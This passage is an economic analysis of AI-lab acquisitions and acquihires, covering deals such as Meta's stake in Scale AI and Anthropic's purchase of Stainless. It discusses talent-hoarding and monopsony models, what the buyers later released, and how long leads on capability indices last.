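- The lab wants only the engineer and has no use for the startup's products or patents.
- No other employer can make full use of the engineer's skills.
- The engineer enjoys working at the startup and would give up some pay to stay.
- Neither employer can pay less than a certain wage, perhaps the one the startup agreed to when it hired the engineer.

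The lab can either offer the engineer a job, in which case the startup can make a counteroffer, or bid for the startup and set the engineer's wage afterwards.

Suppose an engineer produces $10 million a year at the startup and would produce $11 million at the lab. Working at the startup is worth an extra $2 million to the engineer, and the lowest possible wage is $3 million. The lab can offer at most $11 million, so the startup can keep the engineer by paying $9 million, since the extra $2 million makes up the difference.

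If the lab bids for the startup instead, the owners accept $7 million, the amount they would earn by refusing (10 − 3). The lab then pays the engineer $3 million, since nobody else is bidding.

| $ million | No lab interested | Lab offers a job | Lab buys the startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's wage | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Engineer's enjoyment | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Startup's owners | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Lab's profit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
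| Total | 12 | 12 | 11 |

To hire the engineer away directly, the lab would have to pay $12 million to cover everything the engineer produces at the startup and the lost enjoyment. Buying the startup costs only $10 million because nobody compensates the engineer for the lost enjoyment. The lab therefore always prefers to buy in this basic version. The engineer ends up worse off than if the lab had never shown interest, and the total falls by $1 million.

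The harm can occur even when the engineer likes both workplaces equally. Bar-Isaac and colleagues also consider a lab that can offer the engineer a job if its bid for the startup fails. Suppose the engineer produces $10 million at the startup but only $9 million at the lab. Owners who refuse to sell must pay $9 million to keep the engineer, which leaves them $1 million. If the lab can make a final offer, they will sell for that amount. The lab pays $1 million for the startup and $3 million in wages, and makes a $5 million profit on an engineer who was more productive at the startup.

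Buying is less attractive when the lab wants only some of the staff, because it has to pay for the whole startup. If the engineers are productive enough for the lab to hire directly, then with the figures in the table, buying is cheaper only when the lab can use more than seven-ninths of them. The model therefore fits the purchase of nine-person Vercept better than Google's deal with Windsurf, in which Google wanted a small group out of about 250 staff.

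Large technology companies have tried to limit competition for engineers before. Bar-Isaac and colleagues note that Apple, Google, Intel, Adobe and others illegally agreed not to recruit one another's staff, which cost them $415 million. The motive in the model is therefore realistic, but the evidence that acquihires limit this competition is weaker. Ng and Stuart, whose study the paper cites, found that acquired technology workers stayed for 1.75 years, compared with 3.1 years for similar people hired directly. This fits the idea that acquihires bring in people who preferred a startup. But if the buyer had removed the only other good employer, its new staff would have had little reason to leave so soon.

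### Buying before a rival does

Benkert, Letina and Liu (2025), in *Startup Acquisitions*, study two rivals that might each buy a startup to stop the other from getting it. In a simplified example, a startup's team is worth 8 to either lab and costs 10, so neither lab would buy it for its own value. But if one lab buys the team, its products improve and the other lab loses 5. A lab that expects its rival to buy the team would therefore rather buy it first and lose only 2.

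| | If the rival would otherwise buy | If the rival would stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the team | −2 | −2 |
| Don't buy | −5 | 0 |

Buying is the better choice only if the lab expects its rival to buy. More exactly, the chance of that has to be above 40%:

chance that the rival would buy > (price − value to the lab) ÷ loss if the rival buys = 2 ÷ 5

The outcome can therefore depend on what each lab expects the other to do. Neither buys if each thinks the other will stay out, but if each thinks the other is about to buy, they bid against each other. Either would then pay up to 13, which is the team's value of 8 plus the loss of 5 that buying it would avoid. An outsider who saw a sale at 13 might conclude that the team was worth at least that much, when it was worth 8 to both bidders.

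The actual model sets stricter conditions for overpaying. Each lab is either a good or a poor match for the team, and only the lab itself knows which. The labs find out about the startup one after the other. If the first doesn't buy, the second has nobody left to pre-empt, so it buys only if it is a good match and the team is worth more to it than the price. If both labs valued the team at 8, the second would never buy, so the first would have no reason to pre-empt it. The first lab overpays only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to be a good match. If the team could be worth 14 to the rival and the other numbers stay the same, that chance has to be at least 40%.

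Benkert and colleagues call the result talent hoarding, because the team would have produced more if it had stayed at the startup. The startup in their model doesn't compete with either lab, so a purchase can be wasteful even when it removes no competitor. They also find that companies have no reason to hoard technology this way, because a buyer that can't make the best use of a technology can license it to a rival that can, and both gain. A buyer doesn't own its employees, so it can't license them to a rival.

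Some of the model's conditions don't hold for the best-known AI deals. The model works best for young startups that few companies have noticed, whereas Windsurf and Decart each attracted more than one large bidder. When both rivals know about a startup from the beginning, hoarding is still possible but probably less common. Hoarding also becomes less likely as the startup's owners gain bargaining power, which Decart's owners evidently had when they turned down Nvidia.

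Coefficient Bio, with fewer than ten staff and no public product, looks more like the startup in the model. But in the basic version of the model, the owners receive only what the startup would be worth to them without a sale. The reported price of $400 million for a company less than a year old suggests that Coefficient Bio's owners received much more than that.

The incentive to hoard also depends on the number of competing labs. It can grow at first as the number rises above two, but hoarding stops when there are very many, because each lab then loses little when another gains a team. Six labs had highly rated models in July 2026, too few to rule out hoarding.

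### Why Scale AI's customers left

Meta's competitors were among Scale AI's main customers when Meta took its 49% stake in June 2025. A lab that orders training data from Scale has to explain what it wants its next model to learn. Fortune (2025) reported concern that the deal would give Meta new insight into its rivals' work.

Google, Scale's largest customer, reportedly planned to leave and had already talked to Scale's competitors about taking over much of the work. Microsoft and xAI were reportedly looking to pull back too, according to Fortune. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, at first indicated that OpenAI would keep working with Scale, but within days news came that it was phasing the work out. Meta's deal may not have been the cause, since a spokesperson said OpenAI had begun winding down the work before Meta's announcement, according to Storyboard18.

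These customers chose to leave, and Meta had a reason to want them to stay. The deal valued Scale at $29 billion, and each $1 billion that the lost business took off that value cost Meta about $490 million. Meta could still have gained overall if losing Scale had badly hurt its rivals. But Google could turn to other data-labelling companies, and OpenAI was looking at more specialised ones. The departures are therefore weak evidence that Meta wanted to deprive its rivals of Scale, and better evidence that a supplier to several labs loses much of its value once one of them owns a large part of it.

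A minority stake can still keep a startup from rivals if it lets the investor block a sale to a competitor. Benkert and colleagues show that an investor may then do better with a partial stake than with a full purchase. Such deals waste less talent than full acquihires because the startup keeps operating, but companies make them more often. Meta's stake would keep Scale from rivals if it allowed Meta to block a sale to another lab.

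Labs can also withhold assets from rivals without buying anything. When OpenAI moved to buy Windsurf, Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to its Claude models, which made Windsurf less useful for OpenAI to own (IDC, 2026). Anthropic treated Cursor differently after SpaceX took control of it. IDC plausibly attributes this to Anthropic's need for SpaceX's computing capacity.

### What happened to Stainless's customers

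Anthropic's purchase of Stainless fits this view more closely, because Anthropic shut down a service that OpenAI and Google were using. Stainless generated its customers' code libraries, known as software development kits (SDKs), from a technical description of each API and updated them when the API changed. Its customers also included Cloudflare, Runway and Replicate, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Just Bought a Developer Tool Used by OpenAI, Google*.

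In the May 18, 2026 announcement, *Stainless is joining Anthropic*, Rattray (2026) wrote that Stainless would wind down all its hosted products and accept no new customers, projects or SDKs from that day. Customers kept the SDKs they already had and the right to modify them.

Nothing broke immediately. *The Stainless SDK generator wind-down* (2026), a guide from Scalar, which sells a competing product, explains that the difficulty starts when a customer next changes its API and somebody has to update the SDKs without the Stainless generator. Other generators can read the same API description, but they may give the commands different names, which would break programs written for the old ones. The original names are in a Stainless settings file that most competing tools couldn't read. In late September, Stainless still hadn't published an end date for updates to existing projects.

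By then, two of its large customers had alternatives.

| Customer | Before using Stainless | After the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Google | – | Formed a partnership in September 2026 with Speakeasy, a competitor of Stainless |
| Cloudflare | Its engineers maintained the SDKs by hand | Released its own generator, Forge, in September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Built its own SDKs | Unclear |

As part of the Google partnership, Speakeasy open-sourced its generator, which covers seven programming languages. Cloudflare did the same with Forge on September 28 (Cloudflare, *Introducing Forge*, 2026). Cloudflare described Forge elsewhere as an internal tool, so it may have started building it before Anthropic bought Stainless. Either way, anyone can now use two generators that were not open source when Stainless stopped accepting new customers. Several other vendors also tried to win Stainless's customers.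 APIMatic, for example, offered them a free assessment and half off the first year.

OpenAI may have had more trouble. The Information reported that OpenAI's engineers had found their earlier in-house SDKs difficult to maintain, and one of them admitted that "the developer experience was lacking." But replacing Stainless would probably cost little for a company of OpenAI's size. If it needed ten engineers at $1 million a year each, it would spend $10 million a year, less than 0.1% of its 2025 revenue of about $13.1 billion. Anthropic would benefit from that expense only to the extent that it weakened OpenAI as a competitor. Even if Google faced the same cost, inconveniencing rivals could not justify a price of over $300 million.

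Anthropic had other reasons to want Stainless. In its announcement, Anthropic said that agents are only as useful as what they can connect to, and that the Stainless team would help Claude reach more data and tools. The announcement didn't mention the shutdown, but closing the service freed the team for that work. Some customers might have left anyway. OpenAI, for instance, would have had to show an Anthropic subsidiary the details of new API features, perhaps before release. Harm to rivals may have made the deal more attractive to Anthropic, but wanting the team explains the price better.

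### Killer acquisitions in the drug industry

In a killer acquisition, a company buys a startup to end a project that might have competed with its own products. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) looked for such deals in the pharmaceutical industry and found that buyers were less likely to continue developing a startup's drug if it overlapped with a product they already had. By their estimate, which Benkert and colleagues cite, 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions were killer acquisitions.

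At that rate, about one of the twenty AI deals in the table at the start would be a killer acquisition. But there are good reasons to expect a different rate in AI. A patent usually stops other companies from making the same drug, so a buyer that abandons the drug can keep it off the market for years. Stainless's competitors were free to build similar software. Drug companies also have more to protect, since a patented drug may earn high profits for a decade, whereas OpenAI and Moonshot AI overtook Grok 4.5 within nine days of its release. Delaying a competitor by a year is worth less if the buyer's own product will soon be out of date.

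Killer acquisitions are also harder to detect in AI. Drug companies report many of their trials publicly, so researchers can see which projects stop. A lab can abandon a startup's software without telling anyone, and even a public shutdown may not reveal whether the buyer wanted to eliminate a competitor or hire its staff. In an example from Benkert and colleagues, Facebook bought the file-sharing service Drop.io in 2010 and promptly closed it, but also hired its chief executive.

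Nvidia's deal with Groq comes closest to the pharmaceutical cases, because the two companies competed directly. But Nvidia planned to use Groq's designs in its own systems, whereas a company that wanted to suppress the technology would have shelved them. Although the licence was non-exclusive, the deal could still have weakened competition, because customers who want very fast chips may now have one strong supplier where they might have had two.

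### Other bidders and the staff's share

In the monopsony model, one additional bidder can remove the whole advantage of buying a startup. In the earlier example, the engineer produces $10 million at the startup and $11 million at the lab. If there is a second lab where the engineer would produce $10.5 million, the startup has to pay $8.5 million to keep the engineer, so its owners would earn only $1.5 million and would sell for that. But after buying the startup, the first lab would have to pay the engineer $10.5 million to keep the second lab from hiring them. Its total cost would be $12 million, the same as hiring the engineer directly, so it would not buy.

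Bar-Isaac and colleagues acknowledge that competition among possible buyers would reduce the motive. For leading AI researchers, that competition is intense and pay is high. Meta reportedly offered Matt Deitke about $250 million, and on Sacra's figures, half of the $2.4 billion that Google paid in the Windsurf deal went to the people it hired. California law makes it even harder to keep underpaid staff.

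Press reports mostly cover the stars, though, and the model may describe less famous employees better. A specialist whose skills suit only one or two companies has less bargaining power, and most employees have no say in whether their employer is sold. In the model, owning shares doesn't help employees unless the shares also give them some control over the sale. Founders are much better placed, because they help negotiate the deal and take part of the price. A fair test would compare the pay of ordinary acquired staff with that of similar people who had several job offers.

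Rivals can usually find another supplier, as Google did, but this takes longer when the asset is hard to reproduce. A lab that lost access to a chip like Groq's could not replace it in four months, so a purchase that takes scarce hardware off the market could hold rivals back much longer than closing a software service.

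## What buyers gained after the deals closed

Four deals are old enough for us to compare what the buyers paid for with what they later released: Microsoft's with Inflection, Amazon's with Adept, Google's with Character.AI and Meta's with Scale AI. In each deal, a large company hired a startup's leaders to improve its own AI models. If money can buy capability this way, the buyers' models should have moved closer to the best available than they would have without the deals.

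The four buyers chose to make deals rather than being selected at random, so it is hard to isolate the deals' effect. At least one, Meta, made its deal just after an unusually bad release, and a company in that position will probably do better next time whatever it buys. All four also spent heavily on computing and hired other people in the same period.

Progress is also hard to measure because Intelligence Index scores from different months don't always use the same scale. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 in September 2026, but Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* later listed the same model at 37, so a model's rank on a given date is a safer guide than its score.

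### Microsoft and Inflection

Microsoft hired Inflection co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who became head of Microsoft AI in March 2024. He still held the job in late November 2026, when the Chinese outlet 界面新闻's *微软AI首席执行官苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (2026) reported his support for more openness about training. Karén Simonyan, another Inflection co-founder, became Microsoft AI's chief scientist.

Microsoft long had little need for a frontier model of its own because it could use OpenAI's. In late 2025 the two companies renegotiated their contract, freeing Microsoft to pursue the most advanced models independently. Suleyman then set up a "superintelligence" team and moved Simonyan and other senior researchers onto it, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025).

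VentureBeat reported that the team's first three models, released in April 2026, handled transcription, speech and images. Suleyman expected frontier-class language models to take another year or two, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft just shipped the clearest signal yet*. Microsoft's main reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, came out in June, 27 months after the Inflection deal. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) wrote that people preferred its answers to Claude Sonnet 4.6's in blind comparisons. But Sonnet is Anthropic's mid-range line, so the result did not put Microsoft at the frontier.

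In the same post, Suleyman wrote that Microsoft had built every part of the system itself and had not trained on other labs' outputs. If so, the Inflection models that Microsoft licensed for $620 million contributed little or nothing to MAI-Thinking-1. That supports the view that the licence fee was mainly a way to hire Inflection's staff with its investors' consent.

Microsoft's position improved in October, when it finished the first stage of training for a new model, MAI-Base-2. Suleyman told staff that it outperformed the equivalent OpenAI model and had needed a quarter of the compute, according to Ehsan's *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 80 billion of them, about 3%, for each token, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026). Training compute depends on the parameters in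 use, so such a model needs far less compute to train than its full size suggests.

Suleyman's comparison was with the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI had already released GPT-6. It covered only the first stage of training, before a model learns to work through problems step by step, and Microsoft ran the tests privately. In November, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reported that in Microsoft's own tests, its new coding model reached 98% of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price.

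It is hard to say how much of this Microsoft owes to Inflection. Microsoft also had a new cluster of Nvidia chips and was designing its own chips. By August 2026, the superintelligence team had a different leader, Ali Farhadi. Foley (2026) interviewed him in *Microsoft 2.5* about making Microsoft self-sufficient in AI. Farhadi and several other recruits came from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle.

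Without the Inflection deal, Microsoft would probably have kept relying on OpenAI, then started a similar team under someone else when the contract changed. Because of the deal, it already had experienced leaders by then, which may have saved it some months. Inflection would probably have run short of money without the deal. Instead, it appointed a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses.

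### Amazon and Adept

Amazon lost most of the founders it hired from Adept, a startup that had been training models to operate software for people. Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024) reports that Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and four other co-founders moved to Amazon's artificial general intelligence group in June 2024. Amazon also took a non-exclusive licence to Adept's models and datasets for an undisclosed sum.

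AWSInsider's *Amazon Snags Top Execs from AGI Startup Adept* (2024) reported that about 20 people stayed at Adept under its former head of engineering, Zach Brock. If they were the third of the staff who stayed, about 40 people went to Amazon. Adept planned to keep building agents on its own models.

At Amazon, Luan led a new research lab whose first major release was Nova Act, a model and toolkit for agents that work in a web browser. Amazon introduced it in March 2025, nine months after the deal, and made it generally available that December. Luan said Nova Act's customers included Hertz and 1Password and that it had topped a leaderboard for agents.

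Anthropic and OpenAI had both released agents that could use a browser before Amazon released Nova Act, so the deal did not make Amazon the first to offer one. Amazon's general-purpose models were further behind. In mid-July 2026, six labs had a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index (Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Moonshot AI and Z AI), and Amazon was not one of them.

Luan announced in February 2026 that he was leaving to work on something new. GeekWire found that his departure left Kelsey Szot as the only one of the five co-founders still at Amazon. Erich Elsen had left after four months, and Augustus Odena and Maxwell Nye after about a year. Odena and Nye now work for Meta.

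The Adept deal was better for Amazon than the number of departures makes it look. In the 20 months before Luan left, Amazon got about 68 months of work from five founders (4 + 12 + 12 + 20 + 20), out of a possible 100. It also kept Bryan Silverthorn, another Adept recruit, who leads research on training its agent models.

Amazon would probably have released a browser agent without the Adept deal, perhaps somewhat later, since it was already training its Nova models and could see what its competitors were doing. It could also get frontier models from Anthropic, in which it has invested up to $8 billion and whose models it sells to cloud customers. Adept would have needed to raise much more money to keep training large models itself.

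### Google and Character.AI

Google paid mostly to bring back one former employee, Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Shazeer left in 2021 after Google declined to release a chatbot he had worked on, and then founded Character.AI with Daniel De Freitas. In August 2024, Google rehired both, along with part of their research team. The $2.7 billion deal also gave Google non-exclusive rights to the startup's technology, according to Quartz (2026).

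Shazeer owned an estimated 30% to 40% of Character.AI and reportedly made $750 million to $1 billion from the deal, according to NDTV's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?*. He became one of three leaders of Google's Gemini models, with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*.

Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, 22 months after returning. The payment to him alone works out to $34 million to $45 million for each of those months. The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* concluded that paying to bring someone in does not ensure that they will stay.

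Google's models did well for much of that time. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro shared first place on the Intelligence Index with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. By mid-July, however, no Google model scored above 50. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its June target and that Dean and Vinyals, the last two of Gemini's three leaders, were leaving to start a company.

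Yet on October 28, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The departed leaders may deserve some of the credit, since Google was already talking about Gemini 4 in August and they could have made important decisions about it before they left. Still, Google finished the model and took the lead without them, so it looked more like Warren Buffett's example of the Mayo Clinic than his example of a practice that depends on one surgeon.

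Google would almost certainly have stayed a frontier lab without the deal. It was already training Gemini before Shazeer returned, and it had its own chips and thousands of other researchers. His return may have sped up some improvements, and it kept him away from OpenAI for nearly two years. Character.AI kept its chatbot and most of its staff but soon gave up training its own large models.

### Meta and Scale AI

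The evidence that a buyer gained capability is strongest for Meta. In the year before the deal, it lost people to competitors and startups, including Boris Cherny, who went to Anthropic and created Claude Code (Fortune, 2025). Llama 4, released in April 2025, was widely acknowledged as a failure.

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, along with a small group of staff. Wang kept a seat on Scale's board, according to Fortune (2025). Meta then put him in charge of a new research unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

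Wang's unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026, ten months after the deal. LabIndex lists it as fourth on the Intelligence Index at release. It was weaker in coding, where Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it behind Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a test of command-line work. Independent results matter especially for Meta because it had raised Llama 4's published scores by testing special versions that ordinary users couldn't get.

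Meta then released new versions quickly. The August scores come from OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*, the September scores from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), and the October scores from Chen's *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Meta's model | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | 52 | Fourth, 5 points behind the leaders |
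| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Tied with SpaceX for third among US labs, 7 points behind the leader |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3, limited preview | 62 | Third, behind two Claude models |
| October | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Tied for second, 2 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 |

Meta went from a failed model to joint second place in 18 months, reaching it 16 months after the Scale deal. Gemini 4 Carbon overtook Meta's model about two weeks later. The October result was for Muse Wonder Full, which Meta offers only to subscribers of its coding tool. The more widely available Muse Wonder scored 44 in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

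Meta has had some success with consumers too. In October, CNA quoted Mark Zuckerberg as saying that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for its personal agent, Muse, within a month and a half. Meta already reaches billions of people through Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, so the sign-ups owe something to distribution as well as to the model.

Wang was a startup founder with no record as a researcher, so he contributed mainly by recruiting and organising other people. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* reported in June that he had assembled about 100 researchers on multimillion-dollar pay. By April, Meta had hired five founding members of Thinking Machines, according to The Next Web (2026). Meta also lost its longtime chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and the former Apple executive Ruoming Pang, who moved to OpenAI after seven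 months, and it cut 600 jobs in its older research division.

Computing power probably mattered at least as much. Meta had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres and chips (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) reports that the company trained the October models at a data centre drawing about a gigawatt, and attributes their better performance on unfamiliar tasks to larger and stronger base models. People familiar with Muse Spark told Ars Technica that it also used code and datasets from Llama 4, although Meta describes the past year as a complete rebuild.

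If the Scale deal had fallen through, Meta would probably have bought another company. Zuckerberg had discussed acquiring the research lab Safe Superintelligence and the AI search company Perplexity, according to *Meta Befriends Scale AI*. With its budget, Meta would very likely have produced a better model than Llama 4 by 2026. It's less clear that Meta would have come within two points of the leader so soon, because somebody had to persuade a hundred researchers to join a lab with a poor reputation.

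Scale fared badly after its deal, and one investor compared it to a "gutted fish". Within weeks, it cut 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). The office wants regulators to block or undo such deals if they break antitrust law. By December 2025, Scale had also lost Google and other customers and was cutting pay.

Scale's decline raised the real cost of hiring Wang. If Scale's value has halved since the deal, Meta has lost about $7 billion on its shares. Even that loss is less than 4% of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" for computing could mean. Meta's shares carry no votes, so they give it little direct power to stop Scale from selling itself to a rival, although a contract could prevent such a sale.

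### Anthropic's route to the frontier

Anthropic bought almost nothing before acquiring Bun in December 2025, yet its models led the Intelligence Index in July, August, September and mid-October 2026. Of the four buyers, only Meta had a model that scored above 50 in July. A lab can therefore reach the frontier without acquisitions, and a company can stay well behind for years after a large deal.

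But Anthropic is a biased comparison because it is an obvious success. Inflection and Adept also tried to build models without buying other companies, and both lost their founders to larger companies. A fair test would cover every lab that tried to reach the frontier, including those that failed.

Anthropic also got many of the same things without buying companies. Amazon's investment helped pay for its computing, and Anthropic hired people individually, including Cherny from Meta. eWeek's *Google AI Talent Losses Raise Stakes for Gemini* (2026) reported that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on predicting protein structures, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026. Anthropic's record is therefore evidence that labs don't need to buy companies, but it doesn't show that they can do without scarce people.

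Anthropic's success may also have made hiring easier. Researchers want to work where the best models are, so a leading lab can recruit people who would turn down a struggling one. Meta had to offer far more. On this view, companies make large deals partly because they are behind, so comparing buyers with Anthropic makes the deals look less effective than they were.

### Scores for the four explanations

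The table below scores ten deals against the earlier predictions about what the buyer keeps, who stays, what the price depends on, and what happens to licences and rivals' access. A score of 2 means most of the checkable predictions hold, 1 means some do, and 0 means few or none do. A question mark means there is too little evidence to give a score.

| Deal | Technology | Customers | People | Keeping assets from rivals | Main evidence |
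|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Microsoft built its own models under leaders from Inflection |
| Amazon and Adept | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A similar agent followed, but four of five founders left |
| Google and Character.AI | ? | 0 | 2 | 0 | Shazeer co-led Gemini for nearly two years |
| Meta and Scale AI | ? | 0 | 2 | 1 | Wang ran Meta's new lab, and Scale's customers left |
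| Google and Windsurf | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Google took leaders and a non-exclusive licence, but no customers |
| Nvidia and Groq | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Nvidia planned to use the designs, and a competitor lost its leaders |
| Anthropic and Bun | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Claude Code relied on Bun, which rivals can still use |
| Anthropic and Stainless | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Anthropic closed the service and moved the team |
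| Anthropic and Coefficient Bio | ? | 0 | 2 | 0 | Fewer than ten staff and no public product |
| SpaceX and Cursor | 1 | 2 | 1 | ? | The price followed revenue, and Cursor's data helped train Grok 4.5 |
| Total | 8 of 14 | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 3 of 18 | |

Hiring explains these ten deals best, and it would still score slightly higher than technology if a stricter judge took four points off its total. But six of the deals are reverse acquihires, which exist largely to move people, so the selection favours this explanation. In the four full acquisitions, hiring scores 6 of 8 and technology 4 of 6, which is nearly a tie. Adding OpenAI's purchases of Astral, Pierre and Northslope would probably raise the scores for technology and customers.

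The totals also give a deal for nine people the same weight as the $60 billion purchase of Cursor. The eight deals with reported prices add up to about $101 billion, and Cursor accounts for roughly 60% of that. Weighted by price, customers would therefore count for far more than they do in the table.

The predictions concern what buyers wanted, so a high score for people is not evidence that hiring them worked. A company can pay a billion dollars for a researcher and see little change in its models. Meta's results improved the most after its deal, but it also made the most other changes.

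### Data that would settle the question

Labs hold most of the missing evidence, and retention by year is the simplest to collect. A lab would need to publish how many acquired staff remained after one, two, three and four years, with the same figures for people it hired individually into similar jobs at the same time. Kim used census records to make this comparison for older startups, but nobody has published a comparable study of AI labs. The figures should separate founders from other staff and show when their shares vested, since a wave of departures just after that date would suggest that people had stayed for the money.

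An account of what buyers gained should also show where people went. Amazon lost some of what it had paid for when Elsen moved to Databricks, but Shazeer's move to OpenAI also helped a direct competitor of the company he left.

Measuring how much acquired code stays in use would test the technology explanation. Git records who wrote each line and when, so a buyer could work out how much of a startup's code was still running in its products a year later. For a licensed model, the buyer could check whether any later model started from the same parameters or used the same training data. Microsoft's account implies that it reused almost nothing from Inflection's models, while reuse of Bun's code should be high. A low figure could understate how much technology the buyer gained, because engineers who rewrite their old system for a new employer bring the design with them even if none of the original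 code survives.

Labs' internal plans would show which projects they dropped in favour of a purchase. If a lab already had a team building the same product and expected to finish in six months, the purchase saved six months at most. Comparing the purchase price with the forecast cost of finishing would show how much extra the lab paid for that time. If no such project existed, the lab's planning papers might still contain an estimate of what one would have taken. A complete record would also include the deals a lab considered and rejected, as Anthropic did with Decart, and whether its own engineers later built what it had decided not to buy.

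## How long a lead in model capability lasts

Test results are more direct evidence about moats than deals are, because they show how long one lab's best model stays ahead of everyone else's. The Intelligence Index ranks models on a given date, but its scores from different months aren't always comparable. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes an index meant for comparisons over several years.

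### Turning test scores into months

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one number for each model. A plain average wouldn't work, because old tests become too easy to separate the best models and new ones are too hard for older models. Epoch instead fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which gives the score to expect from a model with a given ECI. In its simplest form, the curve is:

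expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ECI − d)))

Here d is the benchmark's difficulty (the ECI at which a model would score 50%), and s sets how steeply scores rise around that point. If s is 0.1, two models with ECIs of 169 and 174 should score about 60% and 71% on a hard benchmark with d = 165. They should score about 98% and 99% on an easy one with d = 130, so the easy benchmark hardly distinguishes them.

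Those two ECIs belong to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 when Anthropic released it on November 9, and that GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record. Epoch had estimated in September that the top score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the gap was worth about four months:

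(174 − 169) ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

OpenAI needed much less than four months. By November 17 its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was roughly level with Fable 5.2, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, put the two at the top of the index. The four-month figure assumes that a rival starts from its latest released model and improves at the usual pace, but OpenAI already had a better model almost ready. Part of any gap between released models comes from when the labs release them, so a four-month gap in scores can close in just over a week.

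The length of a lead in months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Epoch AI found that progress on the index sped up by about 90% in April 2024, around the time labs began to build models that reason at length before answering. At the earlier pace of roughly 7 points a year, a five-point lead would have equaled about eight months.

Small gaps in score are uncertain too. Epoch now calculates the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, which is far from conclusive, but a 99% chance against Claude Fable 5.1. Five points near 170 also may not represent the same improvement as five points near 120, because the spacing depends on the curves Epoch chose to fit.

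### How long leaders have stayed on top

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. According to Epoch AI, 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026 and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

This count makes leads look shorter than they are. Epoch treats any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. It also counts each model's lead separately, although a moat would belong to a lab, and labs often overtake their own models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, but OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. It led again from June 10 to November 18, 2025, with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro. A lab's lead has sometimes lasted five or six months, but both of these runs were shorter than GPT-4's.

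Leads in model capability are short compared with the time an acquisition takes to affect a model. Meta released its first model under Alexandr Wang ten months after the Scale AI deal, and Microsoft released its main reasoning model 27 months after the Inflection deal. A company that buys a team to catch the current leader will probably face a different leader by the time the team has trained a model.

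### How far behind open-weight models are

Any company with enough chips can download and run an open-weight model. The lag between the best closed model and the best open-weight one is therefore how long customers have to pay a leading lab for a given level of capability.

Epoch measured this distance for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. On May 28, the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, with an ECI of 151.6. Closed models had passed that level on November 18, 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. By a direct comparison of scores, open-weight models were a little over six months behind.

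Epoch AI used a more lenient rule for its main estimate because the scores are uncertain. It recalculated the whole index many times, each time using benchmark results drawn at random from its full collection. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a former leader if it beat that leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months under this rule and six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher score.

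The longer figure seems closer to what people usually mean by catching up. The average gap over the same period was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch compares that gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

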